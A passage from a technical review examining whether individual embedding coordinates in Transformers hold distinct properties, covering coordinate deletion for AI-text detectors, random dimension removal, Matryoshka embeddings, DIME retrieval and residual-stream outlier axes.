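| Delete all heads in layer 4 | 84.9 / 72.3 / 72.0 | 82.2 / 78.9 / 69.6 | 92.6 / 92.3 / 87.2 |
| Erase top constituents | 86.7 / 71.4 / 73.1 | 83.1 / 81.4 / 70.9 | 91.8 / 91.5 / 86.1 |
| Erase tree depth | 85.3 / 73.3 / 72.0 | 84.0 / 83.2 / 71.8 | 93.3 / 91.8 / 87.0 |

BERT's row for coordinates is the striking one. Nothing else done to BERT comes close, and the cross-all gain of 14.1 points is the "14%" in the abstract of the 2024 paper. The "9%" that the abstract gives for RoBERTa comes from deleting heads. (For BERT's cross-generator score, an appendix gives 89.5% where the main results give 88.0%. Either way it is a clear improvement on 81.9%.)

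For RoBERTa, deleting coordinates had no special advantage. Across five settings, counting the two SemEval tests, erasing top constituents with LEACE did better than deleting coordinates in four. This fits poorly with the hypothesis that properties sit on individual dimensions, since LEACE removes directions that need not follow the axes. LEACE also had less information, because it learned what to erase from a separate set of labelled sentences and didn't use the detector's performance on a second domain, whereas the coordinate search used two domains. Head selection probably owes much of its lead to its validation set, which contained every domain and generator in GPT-3D.

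The success of head deletion also doesn't show whether individual coordinates hold separate properties. Kuznetsov and colleagues hypothesised "built-in" disentanglement in both heads and coordinates, but a head's output passes through a matrix that can write to all 768 coordinates, so a head can have a well-defined function without having its own set of coordinates.

Deleting principal components, as described earlier, brought no significant improvement. As high-variance components were removed from the RoBERTa embeddings, accuracy fell to chance first for transfer from GPT-4o to davinci-003, then for transfer between domains of davinci-003 text. Transfer between domains of GPT-4o text stayed well above chance even with 90% of the components removed. So some of what identifies GPT-4o text lies along low-variance directions, as the idea of a residual subspace would predict. But the high-variance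 directions also carried information that helped detectors generalise, although the premise was that they mostly hold topic and style.

### What did the deleted coordinates contain?

To find out which properties the search had removed, Kuznetsov and colleagues trained probes on BERT embeddings before and after deleting the coordinates. They used ten tasks that Conneau and colleagues designed in 2018 to test what sentence embeddings encode.

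Raw accuracies are hard to compare across these tasks because chance accuracy ranges from 50% for a yes/no question to 0.1% for picking one word out of 1,000. The last column therefore gives the share of above-chance accuracy that deletion removed. Accuracy on subject number, for example, fell from 37.3 to 22.7 points above chance, a loss of 39%.

| Property | Classes | Before | After | Above-chance accuracy lost |
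|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of 1,000 words the sentence contains | 1,000 | 24.5% | 8.4% | 66% |
| Whether two clauses have swapped places | 2 | 64.0% | 56.3% | 55% |
| Object singular or plural | 2 | 82.9% | 65.7% | 52% |
| Sentence length | 6 | 73.8% | 44.1% | 52% |
| Top constituents | 20 | 60.7% | 36.7% | 43% |
| Subject singular or plural | 2 | 87.3% | 72.7% | 39% |
| Whether one word is out of place | 2 | 64.6% | 60.4% | 29% |
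| Whether two adjacent words have swapped places | 2 | 86.9% | 78.3% | 23% |
| Tense | 2 | 89.2% | 82.7% | 17% |

The tenth property, tree depth, fell from 31.9% to 22.2%.

The 2024 paper overstates the effect of deletion when it describes five of these properties as "almost completely" erased. After deletion, a probe could still identify the right word 84 times as often as chance, and it placed sentences in the right length band 44% of the time, compared with about 17% for guessing.

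More notably, the deletion damaged all ten properties. If BERT kept its properties on separate coordinates, a well-chosen deletion should damage a few and spare the rest. Some of the damaged properties also seem not to harm a detector. When LEACE erased subject number or object number from RoBERTa embeddings, average cross-domain accuracy on SemEval barely changed, from 73.0% to 72.8% and 72.9% respectively. BERT may differ from RoBERTa here, but the simplest reading is that the deletion damaged grammatical number as a side effect.

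The uneven losses give the hypothesis some support, though any deletion would cause part of the unevenness. Telling 1,000 words apart can take hundreds of directions, while tense needs only one, so a smaller embedding should hurt word content more. But tense and object number are both yes/no properties, so this can't explain why tense lost 17% and object number 52%. Object number may be stored on fewer coordinates, or BERT may encode tense more strongly and in more places, so that it would survive almost any deletion. Deleting the same number of coordinates at random and rerunning the probes would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper reports no such control.

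A more convincing demonstration would use two sets of coordinates. Deleting one should remove information about sentence length but not tense, and deleting the other should do the reverse. A single set chosen for a different purpose can't show this separation, however large the losses are.

Kuznetsov and colleagues also tested a detector that estimates the *intrinsic dimension* of a text, roughly the number of independent directions in which its token vectors vary. Removing the same coordinates made this detector less accurate, both across domains and across generators. "Harmful" therefore describes the coordinates' effect on a logistic regression, not on every detector.

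### Other explanations for the gain

The most serious problem is that the BERT gain was measured only on GPT-3D, the dataset used in the search. The search was tuned to raise transfer between GPT-3D's Wikipedia and Reddit texts. StackExchange is the only other domain, and the only one the search hadn't seen, so every cross-domain pair includes Wikipedia or Reddit.

This probably doesn't account for the whole gain. The search targeted two of the six ordered pairs of domains for each generator, and BERT's cross-domain average rose by 9.7 points. If only the targeted pairs had improved, each would have had to rise by about 29 points, which is possible only if they started near 71% or below. Some of the benefit therefore probably extended to StackExchange, though it is unclear how much. StackExchange also resembles Reddit in one important way, since both consist of answers to questions.

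SemEval offers a fairer test, but only for RoBERTa. Deleting the coordinates chosen on GPT-3D raised cross-domain accuracy from 73.0% to 74.5% and lowered cross-generator accuracy from 82.8% to 82.6%. The confidence interval for the cross-domain change, −0.80 to 5.76 points, includes both a small loss and a useful gain. The interval for the cross-generator change is −0.98 to 1.19. Deleting the heads of layer 4 gave intervals above zero in both tests (0.88 to 3.18 and 0.4 to 1.68), as did erasing top constituents in the cross-domain test (0.55 to 4.10).

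An even harder test was to train the detector on GPT-3D and apply it to SemEval, so the whole dataset was new to the detector. In this test, deleting the coordinates lowered cross-domain accuracy from 76.4% to 75.4%.

Another worry is that accuracy depends on a fixed cut-off, and a change of domain can push every score to one side of it. Suppose a detector labels a text as AI-written when its score is above 0. On Wikipedia, AI texts would score about 2 and human texts about −2, but one coordinate is higher there than in the training domain, which lowers every score by 3, to about −1 and −5. The detector then labels every text as human, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, even though every AI text still scores higher than every human one. Deleting the coordinate restores 100%, but so would moving the cut-off to −3.

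A measure that doesn't depend on the cut-off would distinguish the two cases. The usual one is AUC, the probability that a random AI text scores higher than a random human text, and in this example it is 100% throughout. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (Smirnov, 2026) describes a real case of this kind. Subtracting one direction from the representations inside a deployed detector raised the share of AI texts it caught from 0 to 90%, at a false-alarm rate of 1%, but did not improve the AUC on unfamiliar generators. Some of BERT's gain may also come from a better-placed cut-off, but we can't tell from the accuracies alone.

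Another possible cause is scarce training data. In a side experiment, Kuznetsov and colleagues had only a small sample of text from the original GPT-4, and the full RoBERTa embedding gave 64.3% accuracy across domains. Deleting the first layer's attention heads raised this to 80.1%. For davinci-003, with more data, the same deletion raised accuracy only from 81.3% to 83.2%. This comparison is suggestive at best, because the two sets also come from different generators and the experiment removed heads rather than coordinates. Still, if restriction works partly by simplifying the classifier, its benefit should shrink as training data increase.

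Some of the original coordinates probably responded to symbols or layout rather than topic, since stripping unusual characters from the texts changed which coordinates the search chose. Such formatting traces are common in detection datasets. *Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kuznetsov, Kushnareva and colleagues, 2025) examined a later benchmark, COLING, and found that human texts often had spaces before commas, probably left over from preprocessing, while GPT-4o put double line breaks in almost every text. A coordinate that picks up stray punctuation would be worth deleting and might even be a kind of axis-aligned feature, but it would be little evidence of whether BERT keeps topic or sentence structure on particular coordinates.

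The experiment didn't test the native axes against anything comparable, so it doesn't show whether they are special. The comparison with principal components doesn't settle this either, because the selection methods differed as well as the axes.

### Why did Phi-2 not benefit?

Kuznetsov and colleagues report that deleting coordinates helps encoders, often significantly, but doesn't help decoders. In an *encoder*, such as BERT or RoBERTa, every token can draw on the whole text, whereas in a *decoder*, a token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. They tested two decoders, Phi-2 and MiniCPM-1B, and suggest that encoders and decoders arrange their embedding spaces differently.

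For coordinates, there is little evidence for this contrast. Phi-2 is the only decoder with coordinate results, since those for MiniCPM cover only layers of heads and erased concepts. The cross-all gains were 14.1 points for BERT, 2.7 for RoBERTa and 0.0 for Phi-2, so RoBERTa's gain was much closer to Phi-2's than to BERT's. Phi-2 is also more than 20 times the size of either encoder and started from far higher accuracy. After deletion, BERT reached 92.1% across domains, almost the same as Phi-2's 92.2% before deletion, so deletion may have repaired a weakness that Phi-2 didn't have.

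The paper's explanation is the *triangular attention mask*, which stops a decoder's tokens from attending to later tokens. The argument is that the mask limits what attention can express because triangular matrices include no non-trivial rotations. The statement about matrices is correct, but it applies to token positions, not embedding coordinates.

Stack the vectors of a text's $T$ tokens as the rows of a matrix $X$, with $T$ rows and $d$ columns. Leaving aside constants, one attention head computes

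$$AXW,$$

where $A$ is a $T \times T$ matrix of attention weights and $W$ is a $d \times d$ matrix that the model learned in training. The mask makes $A$ triangular. But $A$ combines rows, which are tokens. Only $W$ combines columns, which are the embedding coordinates, and no mask applies to $W$ in either kind of model.

Rotating the axes makes the same point. If $Q$ is a rotation, then

$$(AXW)Q^{\top} = A\,(XQ^{\top})\,(QWQ^{\top}).$$

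The rotated model needs a different $W$, but $A$, including its mask, is unchanged. The mask therefore doesn't favor one set of axes over another in a decoder.

With two or more tokens, the attention matrix $A$ can't be a rotation in an encoder any more than in a decoder. The rows of a rotation matrix are perpendicular to one another. Attention weights come from a softmax, whose outputs are always positive, so in both kinds of model every row of $A$ gives positive weight to the first token. Any two rows then have a positive dot product and can't be perpendicular.

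The mask could matter indirectly, through pooling. In a decoder, the first token's vector reflects only that token and the last token's reflects the whole text, so a mean-pooled embedding averages vectors that reflect, on average, only about half the text. Quaremba, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, tested the effect of pooling in the decoder Llama-3-8B. Their probes read the last token at every layer and average the resulting scores. On four Wikipedia writing tasks, switching to mean pooling lowered AUC by 0.02 to 0.16, and using only the last layer lowered it by 0.04 to 0.08. The Phi-2 embeddings of 2024 were mean-pooled and came only from the last layer. Better embeddings might have changed which coordinates were worth deleting, or left even less room for improvement. Neither effect would depend on how a decoder's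 coordinates relate to properties.

### What later detectors do instead

The 2025 paper by the same first author and the 2026 detector papers described below do not repeat the coordinate search on new data or use coordinate removal as a baseline, so they neither confirm nor refute the 2024 BERT result.

The 2025 paper *Feature-Level Insights* assumes that language models rely on superposition. It applies *sparse autoencoders* to Gemma-2-2b, a decoder. These autoencoders are networks that rewrite the model's internal vector as a combination of a few features from a much larger learned set, each with its own direction. The classifier, XGBoost, uses decision trees that split on one input at a time, so unlike L2-regularised logistic regression, it is sensitive to the choice of axes. XGBoost did better with the learned features than with the model's own coordinates, both on familiar data and on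 new subsets.

This fits the earlier suggestion that a decoder's coordinates aren't well separated, but the learned features also had an advantage because there were more of them. They weren't cleanly separated either. Two features that ranked among the best for recognising text from the GPT and BLOOM families also responded strongly to superficial traits such as sentence length or odd punctuation.

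Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) extended this approach with the same base model in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*. Fine-tuning all of Gemma-2-2b on 610,000 texts gave an AUC of 99.8% on similar data but 85.6% on the official COLING test set, which contains unfamiliar material. A logistic regression on features from an off-the-shelf sparse autoencoder reached 94.2% on the same test set, and 95.9% after the autoencoder was adapted to the detection data. Restricting what a classifier can use seems to help it generalise, as Kuznetsov and colleagues had argued, although the useful units here are learned features rather than coordinates.

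Other detectors rely on directions. *SV-Detect* (Vishnyakov and Gaintseva, 2026) cites the 2024 paper as a method for removing "brittle components" from encoder embeddings, but does the opposite, keeping only what separates the classes. At each layer of a frozen decoder, GPT-Neo-2.7B, it computes one direction that points from human towards AI-written text. It then measures how well a new text's embedding lines up with that direction at each layer, and a logistic regression classifies the text from these few dozen scores. When the test domain differed from the training domain, its F1 score was roughly 7 to 14 points higher than that of a fine-tuned RoBERTa. F1 combines the share of AI-written texts a detector catches with the share of its detections that are correct.

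Quaremba and colleagues compressed each layer to its top 100 principal components, 2.4% of the original dimensions, with little loss in performance. On the hardest of their four benchmarks, using all 4,096 dimensions would have raised AUC by only 0.007 to 0.016. In cross-domain tests on another benchmark, their probes reached an AUC of 0.94 to 0.99, compared with 0.78 to 0.91 for fine-tuned RoBERTa. The high-variance directions in Llama-3-8B therefore contain nearly everything a detector needs, consistent with the 2024 finding that removing such directions hurt detection.

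These two direction-based detectors show that a detector can transfer well without using the native axes. *SV-Detect* does so even with mean-pooled embeddings from a decoder. Like the linear probes discussed earlier, though, neither detector can show whether coordinates carry properties.

*Breaking the Generator Barrier* (2026) trains an encoder to disentangle properties rather than relying on built-in disentanglement. The encoder has a bottleneck meant to filter out traits specific to one generator. AI texts from different generators formed separate clusters with an ordinary encoder but a compact group with the bottleneck.

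Smirnov doubts that any deletion can make a detector both robust and fair. In this account, fine-tuned detectors mostly amplify a direction that already exists in the pretrained model and tracks how predictable a text is. A probe on a frozen encoder, with about 25 labelled texts per class, reached an AUC of 0.893 on unfamiliar generators, compared with 0.831 for a fully fine-tuned detector. But polished human prose is also predictable, and a detector based on the encoder ELECTRA had to flag 69% of formal human writing from other corpora to catch 90% of the text from unfamiliar generators.

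When LEACE was used to erase the direction during training, the detector still transferred to new generators, but the share of formal student essays it wrongly flagged rose by 10.7 points at a matched detection rate. If Smirnov is right, the same trait makes a detector both transferable and unfair, so no choice of coordinates to remove could eliminate the unfairness while preserving transfer. The 2024 experiment averaged its accuracies over whole domains, which would make a bias against the most formal writers hard to see.

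## How much is lost when coordinates are removed at random?

Deleting a random half of an embedding's coordinates usually lowers the performance of a search engine or classifier by only a few per cent. Experiments that remove chosen coordinates therefore need random removal as a baseline. If a probe still works after someone removes 300 hand-picked coordinates, that doesn't show that the property sits specifically in the remaining 468, because a random 468 might have worked just as well. The BERT detectors that improved after a chosen deletion need the same comparison.

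### Deleting half

*Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact* (Takeshita, Takeshita et al., 2025) tested six text encoders on 12 classification datasets and 14 retrieval datasets, where documents are ranked by how similar their embeddings are to a query's. After pretraining, all six models had undergone *contrastive training*, which pulls the embeddings of related texts together and pushes those of unrelated texts apart. The table shows the percentage of the original score that remained after half the dimensions were removed at random, averaged over ten random deletions, and the percentage that remained when PCA was used to halve the number of dimensions instead.

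| Model | Coordinates | Retrieval: random | Retrieval: PCA | Classification: random | Classification: PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPNet | 768 | 97.7 | 99.4 | 96.6 | 99.6 |
| Contriever | 768 | 87.3 | 77.3 | 95.4 | 98.5 |
| E5-large | 1,024 | 95.9 | 90.6 | 97.7 | 99.8 |
| E5-Mistral | 4,096 | 99.6 | 100.6 | 98.2 | 100.4 |
| Paraphrase-MiniLM | 384 | 94.6 | 99.3 | 97.4 | 99.5 |
| Sentence-T5 | 768 | 95.9 | 100.2 | 97.8 | 99.9 |

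The paper puts the loss at under 10%, which is true in every case except Contriever's retrieval. The ten random deletions gave similar scores, as did cutting off the last half of the vector.

Takeshita and colleagues tested whether the result arises because these models use their space badly, with embeddings crowded into a narrow cone or coordinates that duplicate one another. They trained BERT and T5 contrastively and saved copies during training. As training went on, the embeddings spread out and their scores rose, but the share of the score they kept after losing half their coordinates hardly changed. Outlier dimensions didn't explain the result either.

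Sampling explains much of why removing random coordinates changes similarities so little. For a query $q$ and a document $x$, both scaled to length 1, the cosine similarity is the sum $q_1x_1 + \dots + q_dx_d$. The sum of a random half of the terms, doubled, estimates the full sum. If the coordinates are similar in size and roughly normally distributed, and the full similarity is 0.5, the cosine computed from a random half of 768 coordinates is typically off by about 0.03. With 4,096 coordinates, the error is about 0.01. This calculation doesn't depend on what any coordinate means, so it would apply equally to randomly rotated axes.

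Text generation is more sensitive to the removal. Takeshita and colleagues also deleted half of the final vector in two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, just before the step that predicts the next token. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, Llama's score fell from 68% to about 58% and Qwen's fell by only 1 point. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that need worked solutions, both scores fell from over 76% to below 5%. Small errors compound over a worked solution, since a model that gets each token right 95% of the time gets 100 in a row right only 0.6% of the time.

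On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, all four truncated versions scored exactly 50.07. A model can get that score by never answering, because 50.07% of the questions in the development set have no answer. So although both models kept over 96% of their original score, this doesn't show that they could still answer questions.

### Why does classification survive heavier cuts than retrieval?

An error of 0.03 in a similarity can easily reverse the ranking of two documents that score 0.81 and 0.80, while a classifier only has to keep texts on the right side of one boundary. Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, measured this difference in sensitivity by keeping only the first few coordinates of embeddings from models that receive an instruction or a prefix along with the text.

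The model gte-Qwen2 scored 76.3 on classification with two of its 3,584 coordinates, slightly above the 75.7 that E5-large scored with all 1,024. Cutting the models to 128 coordinates lowered clustering scores by about 0.8 points for gte-Qwen2 and about 13 for E5-large. Scores on retrieval and *semantic textual similarity*, which compares a model's similarity scores with human ratings, declined more steadily in every model, though gte-Qwen2 lost only about 1.5 points in retrieval with 512 coordinates.

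Randomly chosen coordinates of gte-Qwen2 gave much the same results as the first ones, so information about sentiment and toxicity must be spread across nearly all the coordinates rather than confined to the first two. The tasks also require very little information. Four of the five classification datasets have yes/no labels, such as whether a film review is positive, and the fifth has product ratings.

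The prompt seems to change how redundant the embedding is. Tsukagoshi and Sasano embedded 10,000 Wikipedia texts with gte-Qwen2 and estimated the intrinsic dimension of the embeddings. The estimate was about 22 with classification prompts and 11 with clustering prompts, compared with 32 to 38 with retrieval and similarity prompts. Intrinsic dimension doesn't perfectly predict robustness to truncation, since clustering had a lower dimension than classification but tolerated less truncation.

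In *When Is 0.1% Enough?*, Kisako, Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2026) combined truncation with *quantisation*, which stores each remaining coordinate in fewer bits. When limited to 0.01% of the original storage, or 11 bits per text, gte-Qwen2 kept 99.5% of its classification score but only 5.9% of its retrieval score. It kept 52.1% of its retrieval score at 0.1% of the storage and 96.0% at 1%. Eleven bits can distinguish at most 2,048 texts, which is enough for a yes/no question but too few to search a large collection. The classification figure came from applying PCA and then a random rotation, so it didn't depend on the native coordinates.

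Individual texts can also change a good deal even when the average is stable. In *Geometric Structure Predicts Per-Example Neighborhood Loss Under PCA Truncation*, Loganathan, Anand and Arivazhagan (2026) used PCA to reduce the embeddings of MiniLM, a small encoder, from 384 dimensions to 64. About half of a sentence's ten nearest neighbours changed on average, but truncation flipped at most 7.2% of a sentiment probe's predictions.

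### What does survival reveal about where a property sits?

Suppose a property depends on $k$ of an embedding's $d$ coordinates, and someone deletes a random half. The probability that all $k$ survive is

$$\frac{\binom{d-k}{d/2-k}}{\binom{d}{d/2}} = \prod_{i=0}^{k-1}\frac{d/2-i}{d-i} \approx 2^{-k}.$$

For a lighter deletion that removes a share $f$ of the coordinates, it is about $(1-f)^k$. The table gives the values for $d = 768$.

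| Important coordinates | All survive, 10% deleted | All survive, 50% deleted | At least one survives, 50% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 81% | 25% | 75% |
| 3 | 73% | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| 5 | 59% | 3.1% | 96.9% |
| 10 | 35% | 0.1% | 99.9% |

Whether a property survives random removal depends on how it is encoded across coordinates. If five coordinates encode it and half of all coordinates are removed, the property survives 97% of the time when any one of the five is sufficient, but only 3% of the time when all five are necessary. Removing a small fraction of coordinates often misses a small set entirely. A property encoded on a few coordinates can therefore easily survive random removal, so its survival doesn't show that it was spread across many.

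Repeating the random deletion helps if one looks at how much accuracy varies between draws as well as at the average. For example, suppose a linear probe detects a yes/no property with 95% accuracy. If the evidence is spread evenly over all 768 coordinates, with independent noise on each, removing a random half of them lowers accuracy to about 88% in nearly every draw. If the evidence is all on one coordinate, accuracy stays at 95% in half the draws and falls to 50% in the rest.

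Scores differed little across the ten random draws in the 2025 study, so general retrieval and classification probably don't depend on a few irreplaceable coordinates. This is weaker evidence about narrower properties, because the scores are averages over a dozen or more datasets, none of which tests for something like tense or sentence length. A coordinate that held tense could have been removed in half the draws without noticeably changing the scores.

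Small targeted deletions are more informative. If three coordinates hold all the information about a property, deleting those three removes it, while a random set of three out of 768 includes at least one of them only 1.2% of the time. If the property is spread out, deleting any three coordinates has little effect. The reverse test, which keeps a small set and deletes everything else, can also find a property that has several full copies, which deleting a single copy would miss. In both tests, the chosen set has to outperform random sets of the same size on texts not used to choose it. This comparison matters because a small set can be enough without being a particular set, as with gte-Qwen2's classification scores, where two coordinates were enough but could be chosen at random.

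### Truncation by design

Some embedding models learn to tolerate truncation. *Matryoshka Representation Learning* (2022), named after the nested Russian dolls, introduced a training method that makes the first part of the vector useful by itself. Instead of computing the training loss $L$ once, on the full embedding $z$, the method computes it for several prefixes and adds the results:

$$\sum_{m \in \{64, 128, 256, 512, 768\}} c_m\, L(W_m\, z_{1:m},\ y).$$

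Here $z_{1:m}$ is the first $m$ coordinates, $W_m$ is a linear classifier for that length, $y$ is the correct label and $c_m$ is a weight. Coordinates 1 to 64 appear in all five terms, while coordinates 513 to 768 appear only in the last, so training tends to put the most widely useful information in the first coordinates.

A coordinate's position matters in models trained this way. *Peeling the Matryoshka* (2026) tested three of them on Wikipedia and scientific papers, measuring how often a text's nearest neighbours belonged to the same fine-grained category. The first coordinates of a vector did better than the same number taken from its end or from a shuffled copy, and the advantage was largest when the fewest coordinates were kept.

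But ordinary models owe their robustness to something else. *To MRL or not to MRL* (Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues, 2026) trained five pretrained models, including BERT and RoBERTa, with and without the Matryoshka loss, keeping everything else the same. The truncated ordinary embeddings nearly always did better until about 80% of the coordinates were removed, after which the Matryoshka versions did better. The early coordinates of the Matryoshka versions also had much higher variance, as expected if training had packed more information into them.

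Even Matryoshka training doesn't give individual coordinates a meaning. Rotating the first 64 coordinates among themselves leaves the same information in every prefix, and the classifiers $W_m$ can compensate for the rotation, so the loss stays the same. The objective orders blocks of coordinates but doesn't depend on the choice of axes within each block.

### When does deleting coordinates improve results?

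Takeshita and colleagues explained the small average loss differently in 2025. They deleted one coordinate at a time and found many "degrading dimensions", whose removal raised the score. In E5-large, 430 of the 1,024 coordinates were degrading, as measured by the average classification score. Deleting coordinates at random would then remove harmful and helpful ones together, and the effects would largely cancel.

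The evidence that these coordinates do harm is weak. For E5-large, single deletions changed a score of about 0.714 by less than 0.001, and if the original score was slightly low by chance, most small changes would raise it. In MPNet, 595 of 768 coordinates looked harmful for retrieval but only 246 for classification. The paper also reports that over 20% of MPNet's coordinates were harmful on five of 13 retrieval datasets. Chance could produce that too. If every coordinate independently had a 40% probability of looking harmful on each dataset, 22% would look harmful on exactly five. Deleting the harmful coordinates together improved Sentence-T5, but apparently on the same benchmark used to identify them, which risks the overfitting that Reunanen described.

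Larger gains have come from choosing coordinates separately for each query. *Dimension Importance Estimation for Dense Information Retrieval* (Faggioli, Ferro and colleagues, 2024) introduced this method, known as DIME. It sets some of the query's coordinates to zero, which removes their terms from the similarity without changing the stored documents. To decide which coordinates to keep, DIME scores each coordinate $i$ as $q_i p_i$, where $q$ is the query embedding and $p$ represents text that probably answers the query. For $p$, DIME can use the average embedding of the top search results or the embedding of an answer written by a language model.

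When Faggioli and colleagues used answers from GPT-4 to choose which 60% of the coordinates to keep, Contriever's nDCG@10 on one test collection rose from 0.675 to 0.752. This measure runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results. Contriever and TAS-B improved on most collections, but ANCE showed no significant gain on any. When the coordinates were chosen using the true relevance labels, ANCE's score on an unfamiliar collection rose from 0.360 to 0.677, which is an upper bound because the labels are the correct answers.

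Campagnano, Mallia and Silvestri (*Unveiling DIME*, 2025) reproduced the gains and explained them as noise removal. D'Erasmo, Campagnano and colleagues (*Statistical Foundations of DIME*, 2026) turned a similar idea into a rule for how many coordinates to keep. They treat a query embedding as a signal $\theta$, representing what the user wants, plus independent noise of variance $\varepsilon^2$ on every coordinate. Keeping coordinate $i$ adds an expected squared error of $\varepsilon^2$, and dropping it adds $\theta_i^2$, so keeping it lowers the expected error only when $\theta_i^2 > \varepsilon^2$. With $\theta_i^2$ estimated from DIME scores, the rule kept 43 to 63% of coordinates for Contriever and TAS-B and over 90% for ANCE, generally with no significant loss compared with keeping the best fixed share of coordinates.

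This explanation doesn't require meaningful axes. After a random rotation, the signal's coordinates would be roughly normally distributed. If they were typically as large as the noise, 68% of them would fall below the threshold, and dropping only those would cut the expected squared error by 48%. Native axes would have an advantage only if they concentrated the signal more than random ones do. In DIME, a coordinate can also be noise for one query and essential for the next, whereas a coordinate that held a fixed property would have the same role in every text.

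Later methods use more information to choose which coordinates to keep. D'Erasmo, Trappolini and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Dimension Importance Estimation with Pseudo-Irrelevance Feedback for Dense Retrieval*, added documents that are probably irrelevant, and reported average gains of up to 14% in nDCG@10 over the full embedding. Wu, Zhang and Nie (2026), in *Learning to Select*, trained a small network on relevance labels to predict which coordinates each query needs. On SciFact, a collection of scientific claims, keeping 30% of the coordinates raised the score of a small Qwen embedding model from 0.702 to 0.839, while DIME reached only 0.705. Much of the gain probably comes from the labels, since a linear transformation trained on labels reached 0.774 while keeping every dimension.

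Deleting directions other than the native coordinates can also help on unfamiliar domains. *More Than Efficiency* (Zuo and Khashabi, 2026) ran PCA on the queries of a new domain and discarded the 10% of components with the least variance, which improved retrieval in 95 of 126 combinations of model and dataset. Kuznetsov and colleagues had found no significant benefit from removing low-variance components, but they retrained a classifier after each deletion, and a retrained classifier can give an unhelpful direction little weight. Retrieval by cosine similarity has no such weights to adjust, so deletion can help it more, whichever axes are used.

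## Why would a Transformer's own axes differ from any other axes?

In trained Transformers, a few coordinates of the residual stream hold values many times larger than the rest, a pattern that random axes would almost never show. In theory, the architecture should produce almost no such difference, because rotating the residual stream doesn't change what the model computes if the surrounding weights are rotated to match. The main suspected cause is Adam, the algorithm used to train most language models, because it sets a separate step size for each weight.

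### The symmetry and its small exceptions

Some matrices in a Transformer read from the residual stream. They compute the inputs to attention and to the MLP neurons, and the last of them, the *unembedding*, turns the final vector into a score for each possible next token. Others write to the stream, including the token table and the output matrices of the attention and MLP blocks. The replacement described earlier for $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ works for all of them: every reading matrix becomes $W_{\text{read}}Q^{\top}$ and every writing matrix becomes $QW_{\text{write}}$. Then

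$$W_{\text{read}}Q^{\top}(Qr) = W_{\text{read}}\,r, \qquad Qr + QW_{\text{write}}h = Q\,(r + W_{\text{write}}h).$$

The first equation means that every block receives the same input as before. The second means that the stream stays rotated by the same $Q$ after each addition. The original model and its rotated copy therefore give identical outputs for every text, although almost every coordinate has a different value.

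Without normalisation, any invertible matrix would do in place of $Q$, with its inverse in place of $Q^{\top}$. Normalisation divides a vector by its overall size, which rotations preserve and most other matrices don't, so it narrows the symmetry to rotations. The standard version, LayerNorm, also does two things that depend on the axes:

$$\mathrm{LN}(r) = \gamma \odot \frac{r - \bar r\,\mathbf{1}}{\sigma(r)} + \beta.$$

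Layer normalization subtracts the mean $\bar r$ of the coordinates from each one, divides the results by the coordinates' standard deviation $\sigma(r)$, then multiplies coordinate $i$ by a learned gain $\gamma_i$ and adds a learned constant $\beta_i$.

Subtracting the mean removes the vector's component along $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$. That direction makes the same angle with every axis (about 88 degrees when $d = 768$), so this step can't favour one coordinate over another. Rotating the vector before or after the step gives exactly the same result, as long as the rotation leaves that direction fixed.

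The gains are a bigger problem for the symmetry argument, and how big depends on where the model normalises. Many recent models normalise a copy of the stream just before each block reads it. The gains can then be folded into the reading matrix, since $W(\gamma \odot x)$ equals $W\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\,x$, and they never multiply the stream itself. BERT and RoBERTa normalise the stream after each addition, so every gain directly multiplies a coordinate of the embedding. Their architecture therefore makes the coordinates slightly less interchangeable than the symmetry argument implies.

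### Testing for arbitrary axes

Tim Dettmers, who worked on storing large models in fewer bits, noticed that certain residual coordinates reach values up to 20 times larger than those of any other coordinate. In 2023, Elhage and colleagues asked why these outliers line up with the axes. If a model's features pointed in arbitrary directions, a large feature would be spread over many coordinates.

They studied a language model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 residual coordinates. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 of the coordinates exceeded 6 in absolute value somewhere in a test batch of 131,072 tokens. Since the threshold of 6 is arbitrary, they also wanted a measure that didn't need one, and chose *kurtosis*, which describes how heavy the tails of a distribution are. For the entries of one token's vector,

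$$\kappa = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)^4}{\left(\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)^2\right)^2}.$$

Fourth powers make this number very sensitive to a few large entries. It is about 3 for 1,280 entries drawn from a normal distribution, but changing one entry to 20 standard deviations raises it to about 74.

If the axes were arbitrary, we would expect the entries of a residual vector to have a kurtosis of 3. A residual vector is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how active the feature is. A random direction can be drawn by filling a vector with independent normally distributed numbers and rescaling it, so each entry behaves like a draw from a normal distribution. Sums of normal variables are normal, and a normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. Elhage and colleagues averaged the kurtosis over many tokens and found values far above 3 in the trained model. When they randomly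 rotated the same vectors, the kurtosis fell to almost exactly 3.

A kurtosis well above 3 shows that the axes are unusual, but a kurtosis of 3 doesn't show that they are arbitrary, because normally distributed features could lie along the axes and give the same value.

### What could break the symmetry?

Elhage and colleagues then tried to eliminate the possible causes. One was LayerNorm, and another, which Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein had suggested, was rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so adding a small number to a very large one loses digits. A model might therefore do better by keeping large and small features on separate coordinates.

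| Experiment | Result | What it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Train with a LayerNorm variant that skips the mean subtraction and has one shared gain | Same performance, tails as heavy or heavier | LayerNorm's dependence on the axes |
| Rotate the weights of that trained model | Changes in loss far smaller than those between random seeds | Rounding when the model runs |
| Train with one fixed rotation between the stream and all the layers | Same performance; kurtosis 3 in the stream, heavy tails inside the layers | Rounding in the stream during training |
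| Train with a different fixed rotation at every read and write | Same performance; kurtosis 3 in the stream, only slight tails inside the layers | Any need for a common set of axes |

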